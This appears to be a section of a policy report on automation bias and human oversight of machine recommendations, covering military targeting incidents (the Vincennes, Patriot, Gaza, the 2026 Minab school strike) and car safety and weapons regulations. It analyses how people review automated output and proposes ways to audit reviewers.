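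The captain relied on what his crew called out, and Fogarty thought he might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a small display to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens. He also concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led crew members to distort the data without realising it.

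During a gun battle, the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The crew had several independent checks, but none settled whether the aircraft was a threat. They radioed warnings and received no answer. They had a timetable of civilian flights, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. The captain of a nearby frigate judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

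The case suggests that people can disregard good machine data. A screen on the ship showed the correct numbers, but the person who had to decide heard different ones. This is not an example of algorithm aversion, because nobody on the ship weighed the machine's advice and rejected it.

### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot can engage both aircraft and missiles, and its software had classified the two jets as missiles.

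In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently coming towards them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent a signal to the aircraft's transponder but received no reply, probably because the transponder had lost power. Participants in the experiment with identification aids later faced the same problem. The crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

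The inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the crew's training taught them to react quickly and trust the system but did not focus on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so their decision to fire was not careless given what they saw.

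According to a 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, which was only about one for every 20,000 sorties but nearly one in five of the batteries' targets. The share was this high because enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights, the same base-rate effect as in the calculation for collision warnings.

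The Board wanted operators to have more control over what a battery does, but on the *Vincennes*, more reliance on the system might have saved the airliner. A general instruction to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have made one of these two mistakes more likely. In both cases, a second source of information that arrived in time would have helped the decision-makers more than such an instruction.

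### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The evidence on Israel's targeting systems in Gaza comes mainly from anonymous officers and the military's replies to them. Israeli intelligence staff used at least two systems in the war that began in October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to the officers, Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

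The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses Gospel. In a 2023 statement on its website, it said the aim was "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Agreement is a poor measure of quality, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces a complete match. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that staff used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 in a day. He said the military attacked half of these. This figure does not show whether reviewers rejected the other half or the air force had no time to attack them.

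*Lavender* (2024), by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine, is the best-known account of the system and draws on interviews with six intelligence officers. They told him that at its peak Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system was right about 90% of the time. From then on, according to these officers, the military let staff treat Lavender's list much like an order, without examining the raw data behind each name.

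One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. A woman's voice on an intercepted call meant the system had marked the wrong person. The officer said he added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". His account resembles that of the American targeter who found himself clicking "accept" again and again, but he also describes what he checked.

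Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 9,250 hours at 15 minutes each. The 20-second check saved time, but it could detect only one kind of mistake. A male teacher or police officer whom the system had misclassified as a fighter would still pass. If 10% of the list was wrong, about 3,700 people on it were mislabeled.

Even the 90% figure is uncertain. Abraham's sources said that the number of people on the list depended on where commanders set the cut-off, so the sample is weak evidence of accuracy after any later change to the cut-off. The result also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. One source said that developers had included civil defence workers in the training data.

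The Israeli military denied the central claims in a statement to the Guardian, which published the officers' testimony on the same day. The military said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

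Part of this conflict may be between rules and practice, since a directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. But the two sides directly contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant. A week later, the Guardian reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find members of Hamas, though he said that people made the decisions. His talk makes the broad denial harder to accept but does not show how staff used Lavender during the war. The Guardian's first report adds little independent support, because Abraham had shared his interviews with the newspaper.

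Later reporting casts doubt on how large a role AI played. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues, New York Times, 2024) describes an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. It also reports that the military used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and then relied on an untested way of finding new ones with AI. On this account, people's decisions about how much harm to accept explain much of the death toll, even where the machine had identified a fighter correctly.

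In the Washington Post article *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war*, Dwoskin (2024) reports that senior officers argued about whether the machines' recommendations got enough scrutiny. The military told her that an officer must approve each recommendation and that the tools had reduced harm to civilians. The approval requirement doesn't contradict Abraham's account, since his sources were also approving targets. Outsiders cannot determine whether the scrutiny was adequate without records of the reviews. It is established that AI helped prepare targets in Gaza, but its accuracy and the quality of the human review remain in dispute.

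### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Most of what outsiders know about the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike comes from *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times in September. The article relies on anonymous officials, including some who took part in the inquiry.

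They said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The public learned this more slowly. In early March, Stewart and Ali reported that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible (*Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Central Command then appointed a general from outside the command to lead a formal investigation (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). The Trump administration at first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from a Tomahawk, a US missile that Iran does not have (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). In June, President Trump still said that people might never know who was at fault (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*).

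Sources also disagree about the number of dead. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by Spain's EFE news agency, lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave the same total in April, but counted seven parents, a bus driver and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Tehran Times' *Minab hosts Women’s Day rally commemorating Shajareh Tayyebeh School victims* gives the Iranian authorities' final toll as 168 dead and at least 95 wounded. Reuters' *Trump casts doubt on US striking Iran school on war’s first day* (2026) reports more than 175 dead.

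In March, Fox News quoted a journalist who doubted the Iranian figures, partly because they included boys at what she believed was a girls' school. EFE later reported that the school had 403 pupils of both sexes, which resolves that objection.

The number and timing of the missiles are also unclear. Bloomberg's sources describe two, while Tehran Times cites evidence of three. A weapons expert told Stewart and Ali that the strikes on the school and the neighbouring compound were simultaneous or nearly so, but a photo caption published by Fox News puts two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the longer interval is correct, someone watching the site might have seen children after the first strike and tried to prevent the second, but none of these accounts establishes whether anyone was watching.

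### How an old entry survived

The building had changed long before the war. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that a wall separating the school from the naval base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times, images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website.

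At least one US analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which staff use to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises earlier reporting that this database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entries, and has an automated replacement that is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry, so the database continued to list it as a military facility.

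The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, a year after commercial images showed the playground. If both reports are correct, the age of the imagery cannot fully explain the mistake. The reviewers may have had poorer-quality pictures, or looked only for the coordinates of a building whose purpose they thought they knew. A newer picture would have helped only if someone had used it to check whether the building was labeled correctly.

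According to The New Indian Express, investigators found high confidence in the military classification at every stage of the review. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all seem to have started from the same wrong entry, as in the earlier example with 50 civilian buildings in an old database.

Two further checks might have brought in new information. The first is target vetting, an optional step in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command did it. The second is a review by specialists in reducing civilian harm, who map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. These reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had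 cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the team looked at the Minab site. The cuts were only part of the reason, since commanders had also decided to leave the team out of planning.

The cuts could have left too few people to make even a simple check of each target. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that it takes five minutes to compare a target with a current public map and search for the name of the place. Checking 1,000 targets then takes 83 hours, which is about one working day for ten people or two working weeks for one. The staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express, which was enough time for ten people to make this check but not for one. Officials involved in the inquiry were not sure that a real review would have raised doubts about the school, though a search that found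 its website should have done so.

### What Maven did, and what staff expected of it

The old entry went into the Maven Smart System with the other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. The officials told Bloomberg that preparing target lists had taken staff hours in past conflicts. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in minutes. The officials said the order for an overwhelming opening attack had also left less time to check targets.

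They also said that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contracts do not promise.

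If staff assumed that an entry was current because Maven had not flagged it, they made much the same error as a driver who does not brake because no warning has sounded. But a collision warning system is built to detect obstacles, while Maven, if Palantir is right, was not built to detect stale data, so the lack of a warning was no evidence that the entry was current. Whether this counts as automation bias depends on what staff could see. The school's website and recent images were public, but the 2019 note was in a system that the people developing the target may never have opened.

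After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. They have already found some anomalies, which suggests that the school's entry was not the only bad one. Functions that read only the main database would still miss a note stored elsewhere. Some targeting experts propose a comparison with public maps, which would be an independent check. Staff who know about the new functions may also check less themselves, because they have more reason than before to expect an alert.

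### People, software or both

Military Times, citing the news site Semafor, reported that former military officials blamed humans, not AI, and pointed to the old data that people had put into Maven. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism.

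Even without AI, people can pick the wrong target and fail to catch the error. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that planners had located the wrong building and that none of the databases they used to check it showed the embassy's current address.

Maven may still have made a difference in 2026. When software prepares a target list in minutes, staff have less chance to notice a bad entry, and commanders can plan more strikes than their staff can check. The officials in Bloomberg's account blame reliance on AI along with old intelligence, a rushed schedule and missing reviewers. That explanation is more plausible than blaming only the people or only the software, but outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

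Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps staff process information quickly, while humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The published accounts of Minab don't contradict him, since humans reviewed the site and no report claims that software ordered the strike. But the people who used that authority seem to have had the wrong information and little time.

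In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon has not answered publicly. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Military Times attributes hundreds of strike coordinates to Maven as a whole. Neither links Claude to the school. The evidence that Maven was involved comes from anonymous officials. Its share of the blame is disputed, and it is unknown what part, if any, a language model played.

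### The UN finding and the unpublished inquiry

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the finding covers Minab and a strike in Lamerd the same day that killed 22 people. The mission wrote that US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

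The important word for the people who reviewed the target is "feasible". A pilot or missile crew with seconds to react can do little to verify a building's use. But the school was a fixed site that had been in the database for years, and its entry could have been corrected from public information at any time before the war. Time was short in February largely because of the government's own schedule.

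The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. The elections took place on 3 November, and ABC Color reported at the end of the month that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions.

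A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. But the 30 days would not begin as long as the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished.

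## Official tests and rules before use

Approval tests and legal duties determine what carmakers and armed forces must show before people depend on a system. Carmakers must provide a lot of evidence about the machine but very little about how drivers respond to it. The rules for armed forces repeatedly refer to human judgement but contain almost no measurable standard for it.

### The American braking standard

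In May 2024 the US road safety regulator NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which makes automatic emergency braking (AEB) compulsory on nearly all new cars and light trucks. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* lists its main requirements. The car must warn the driver with a sound and a visual signal, brake by itself if a collision is imminent, and report its malfunctions. The braking must work at 6 to 90 mph (10 to 145 km/h) for vehicles ahead and at up to 45 mph (73 km/h) for pedestrians.

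The braking system must operate at 90 mph, but it is tested only up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and does not have to prevent a crash above that speed. The car fails a test if it touches the target. At up to 50 mph (80 km/h), it must stop behind a stationary vehicle without any braking by the driver. At the highest test speeds, a test driver or a robot brakes moderately about one second after the warning, and the car must add the rest of the braking needed. In other tests, some of them at night, the car must avoid a pedestrian dummy at up to 40 mph (65 km/h).

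The only human contribution is therefore a scripted press on the brake. Assuming that a driver always reacts after one second is useful for comparing cars, but it is unrealistic. More than a quarter of the drivers in Victor's test-track experiments hit an object while looking at it. The tests check that a warning sounds, but not whether a distracted person would understand it.

FMVSS 127 also includes two tests for false activation. The car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars, and the system must not brake noticeably in either case. These tests can reveal gross errors but provide little evidence of how often a car brakes without need. The hypothetical car in the earlier calculation, which gave a false alarm in one of every 1,000 harmless situations, would pass both tests 99.8% of the time if they were typical situations. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm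 rate is below one in 10,000, a carmaker would need about 30,000 harmless situations with no false alarms. Some causes are also hard to anticipate. Lorry drivers have told regulators that the shadow of an overpass triggered braking, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, although FMVSS 127 does not apply to heavy lorries.

Carmakers object most strongly to the requirement that cars avoid contact at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). Their association sued in January 2025. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that its head, John Bozzella, has said the standard would make braking "unpredictable and erratic". The earlier formulas partly support this complaint. At 80 km/h, a car has to start braking hard 1.4 seconds before the predicted collision, but a driver can still swerve until about 0.9 seconds before it. A car that passes the test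 will therefore sometimes brake for a driver who was about to steer around the obstacle. At 100 km/h the conflict is smaller than it looks, because in that test the driver is already braking and the car only has to brake harder.

The compliance date is still 1 September 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move both dates back by two years. The old dates apply until NHTSA adopts a final rule, as Jacob notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (2026), although some trade publications reported the extension as settled. The agency argues that the technology has progressed more slowly than expected. In its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking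 Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

The delay would affect how well AEB works more than whether cars have it. By the end of 2023, 20 carmakers had fitted it to at least 95% of their vehicles under a voluntary agreement, and AEB roughly halved front-to-rear crashes without having to meet this standard. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. That benefit would have to come largely from better performance at high speeds and in the dark, where current systems fail.

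### UN and European rules for cars

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union applies, sets a lower standard for AEB than the American rule. A car travelling at up to about 40 km/h must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, but one travelling at 60 km/h may still hit it at up to 35 km/h. A car may also fail up to a tenth of its test runs against other vehicles. At 40 km/h, hard braking can wait until 0.7 seconds before the predicted collision, when it is too late to swerve. Designers can therefore pass these tests while leaving the driver to choose between braking and swerving. To avoid a collision above about 50 km/h, the car would have to brake while the driver could still swerve, so the American and UN limits also reflect different views of how early a machine may overrule a driver.

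UN Regulation 171, which covers partial driving automation, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention, give increasingly strong warnings if not, and stop if the driver does not respond. The original version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but later amendments allow hands-free driving on motorways. Authorities check the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer has to report safety-relevant events, which could eventually show how drivers behave after months of use. The United States has no comparable approval for partial automation. NHTSA can only act against defects after cars are on the road, as it did with Autopilot.

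Since July 2026, all new cars in the EU have also had to warn distracted drivers. A camera tracks the driver's gaze. Above 50 km/h, the car warns drivers who look down for 3.5 seconds, and at lower speeds it warns them after 6 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels 97 metres in 3.5 seconds, but an attentive driver could have stopped it within 90 metres. The warning therefore limits long distractions but comes too late for an emergency that begins as the driver looks away.

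Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, goes further than the law. In its 2026 test programme, a tester imitates several kinds of inattention, such as one long look away, repeated glances at a phone, or sleep. Cars earn more points if they also respond to the driver's state, for instance by making collision warnings more sensitive. Researchers have published little evidence that such adaptation prevents more crashes than well-chosen fixed warnings.

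| Test | What the human does | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Nothing, or brakes on schedule | Whether the car touches the target |
| UN Regulation 152 | Does not intervene | Whether the car avoids the target or slows enough |
| EU distraction warning | Looks away on instruction | Whether the warning comes in time |
| UN Regulation 171 | Supervises, or deliberately stops doing so | Whether the car steers, warns and stops as designed |
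| Euro NCAP driver monitoring | Imitates distraction, sleep or illness | Whether the car detects the state and responds |

People take part in the last three tests, but they are acting and know what will happen. None of the five tests requires a manufacturer to surprise ordinary drivers and count how many react in time. The EU test for drowsiness warnings comes closest, since at least ten people have to become tired. It measures whether the system detects their drowsiness, and a system can pass by detecting it only about 40% of the time.

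### The Pentagon's directive

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), last revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It also does not require a "human in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase never appears in it. A Pentagon official nevertheless told Lyngaas in May 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

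Whether the directive covers software that only recommends targets depends on where the software runs. A weapon that finds, tracks and prioritises targets by itself counts as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator selects what it attacks. The Pentagon has to test such a weapon realistically, give it an interface that trained operators can understand, and train them to exercise judgement. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and its text does not settle whether a separate program that ranks targets for many different weapons, as Maven does, is part of each weapon or an information system outside the directive.

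Even where the directive applies, it requires less evidence when a person approves each target. Before the Pentagon fields most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that interfaces and training have been shown to allow appropriate judgement. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. The exemption makes sense if the operator really chooses the targets, but it also covers weapons whose operator clicks "accept" on every entry. That operator has formally selected the targets, even though their share of the decision is zero by Douer and Meyer's measure.

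On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear from public reports whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. The order also calls for military AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter that a quick revision could shorten testing or reduce the role of human judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the version then in force an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks of autonomous weapons.

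CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should cover the software that directs weapons as well as the drones and missiles. Its proposed definition includes any software that can "select and engage" targets without further human intervention. But a program that proposes 1,000 targets and waits for a person to approve each one would still not count as an autonomous weapon, because it does not engage anything by itself. The paper also suggests covering any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This wording would include Maven, and it fits the problem better because a wrong recommendation can lead to deaths even if someone approves it.

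Another Pentagon document, a targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 but did not publish, points towards a smaller role for the person. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on it. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and foresees others "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The person would then supervise the AI and could veto its actions, instead of consenting to them first. Supervisors would face the same problems as drivers of partly automated cars, who must watch for long periods and have little time to react. Under the doctrine, staff should also avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human control. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

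In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after its release. The survey cannot show how common these problems are, because the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects and some of the ten surveyed were at an early stage. But the office that helps projects apply the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, so the projects could not expect much help.

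### Duties that apply to every attack

The law of armed conflict is stricter than the directive in that its duties apply to each attack, not only to the approval of a system. These duties include the limits on lawful targets (distinction) and on expected harm to civilians (proportionality) described earlier, but the most relevant to a reviewer is the duty of precaution. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. The United States has not joined the treaty that sets out these duties in detail, but it accepts the basic principles as binding.

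A car that passes its approval test counts as approved wherever it drives. No test could approve targeting software for every situation, because the software's accuracy may fall with the weather or the enemy's tactics, and labelling a target correctly does not show whether an attack would be proportionate. A test can still help a commander decide which further checks are feasible and necessary. If the software was right 60% of the time in similar conditions, a commander who ordered a strike based solely on its output would find it hard to claim to have taken every feasible precaution.

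Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol also requires states to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States does such reviews under its own policy. Lawyers disagree on whether a program that recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare" or just a source of information. Under a Pentagon memorandum in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, legal reviews of anti-drone weapons should generally be finished within ten days, and officials should treat delays as an operational risk. Ten days may be enough for a weapon that shoots at drones, especially if lawyers have already reviewed a similar one, but it would be very little for software whose errors depend on where and how people use it.

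The International Committee of the Red Cross has made recommendations specifically for decision support, under which the software should support human judgement without replacing it. The committee also asks armed forces to make sure that users can compare the output with other sources, and to slow the process down where necessary to give them time to do so. These recommendations are not binding, but they fit the evidence better than a simple demand for human approval, because they concern what the person can check.

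UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have mostly not dealt with decision support. A group of government experts has negotiated possible rules, with a mandate to report to a review conference in 2026. Its draft covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so it excludes software that gives a person a list of targets. In 2024 the UN General Assembly opened a broader discussion of military AI that includes decision support, but that discussion has not produced binding rules.

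### A law on automation bias that misses both fields

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, reject that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias. Article 14 mentions this danger especially for systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, a description that fits a system that ranks targets.

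The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which lawmakers argued were better governed by international law. Article 14 also largely does not apply to cars, because vehicle regulations cover them, although the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The one major law that explicitly mentions automation bias therefore does not directly protect drivers or targeting analysts.

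The experiment with air traffic controllers suggests that awareness of automation bias would not be enough. Article 14 has a stronger requirement for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the authorities. Even this rule does not guarantee an independent check, because two people looking at the same blurred face may make the same mistake.

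### Does approval show control?

Critics such as the congressional witnesses in Oliverio's report doubt that approval alone ensures control. The Pentagon responds mostly by stressing that humans have the authority to decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Michael Kurilla, the former head of Central Command, makes a better argument for the software. He says AI combines hundreds of thousands of data points into a coherent picture, which gives commanders an advantage in making decisions. A commander who sees a recent image and a radio signal together may well judge a target better than one who has to search for them in eight programs.

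Software can improve the average decision and still leave reviewers unable to catch its errors, so critics and defenders can both be right. Neither side has produced a comparison of staff with and without the software, on the same cases and under the same time pressure. Such a test could count the valid and false targets each group accepted. The Pentagon could run it on old cases whose true answers are known, without endangering anyone.

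In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) accepts that current oversight cannot keep up with machine speed but wants governments to redesign it rather than abandon it. He suggests that allies agree in advance which judgements must stay with people. In British targeting, he explains, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a local community against the forces that depend on its support. This is a good reason to measure oversight by more than the number of wrong labels it catches. But a policy adviser who starts from a false database entry will reach the wrong answer, so the redesign has to cover the evidence advisers receive as well as the division of roles.

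### Ways to check the reviewers

One proposal, a minimum review time, would prevent 20-second approvals and in practice limit the number of targets. With the ten reviewers assumed earlier, a ten-minute minimum would allow only about a fifth of Maven's reported capacity. Support for the proposal comes mainly from models in which more time brings more evidence. A reviewer who has only one blurred image may simply wait out the ten minutes. The rule would also need an exception for forces under attack, which commanders might use too often.

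Armed forces could also require reviewers to record their reasons. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gives this some support. Students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or accuracy. Records also help investigators, who otherwise know only that somebody approved. But "matches the database" would have been a true but useless reason at Minab. It would be better if reviewers had to give the date of the newest evidence and one source that the software did not use. If a language model fills in the form, the record does not show the reviewer's reasoning.

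Seeded errors are false entries that supervisors secretly add to the list to see whether reviewers reject them. Airport security already uses a similar method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. The process-plant experiment described earlier supports showing people errors during training, which is not quite the same as testing them at work. Seeding also measures the share of false entries that a reviewer accepts, which the target-list calculation depended on. Twenty seeded entries would usually be enough to tell a reviewer who accepts 20% of false entries from one who accepts 60%, but a reviewer would have to reject about 150 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the share is below 2%. Supervisors would also need a reliable way to remove every seeded entry before it could reach a weapon, so seeding is safer in exercises than in war.

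Finally, independent staff could audit a sample of the candidates that reviewers or the software rejected. As the earlier sampling calculation showed, this is the only way to find out what the list leaves out. It can also reveal reviewers who distrust good advice. But wrongly rejecting a target mainly endangers a force's own soldiers. To protect civilians, auditors would also have to examine accepted targets and find out after the strike who was there. For this, armed forces must record civilian harm, which Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, accuses the British defence ministry of failing to do. Without such records, a false approval may count as a success in the statistics and, if the software learns from past approvals, in its training data.
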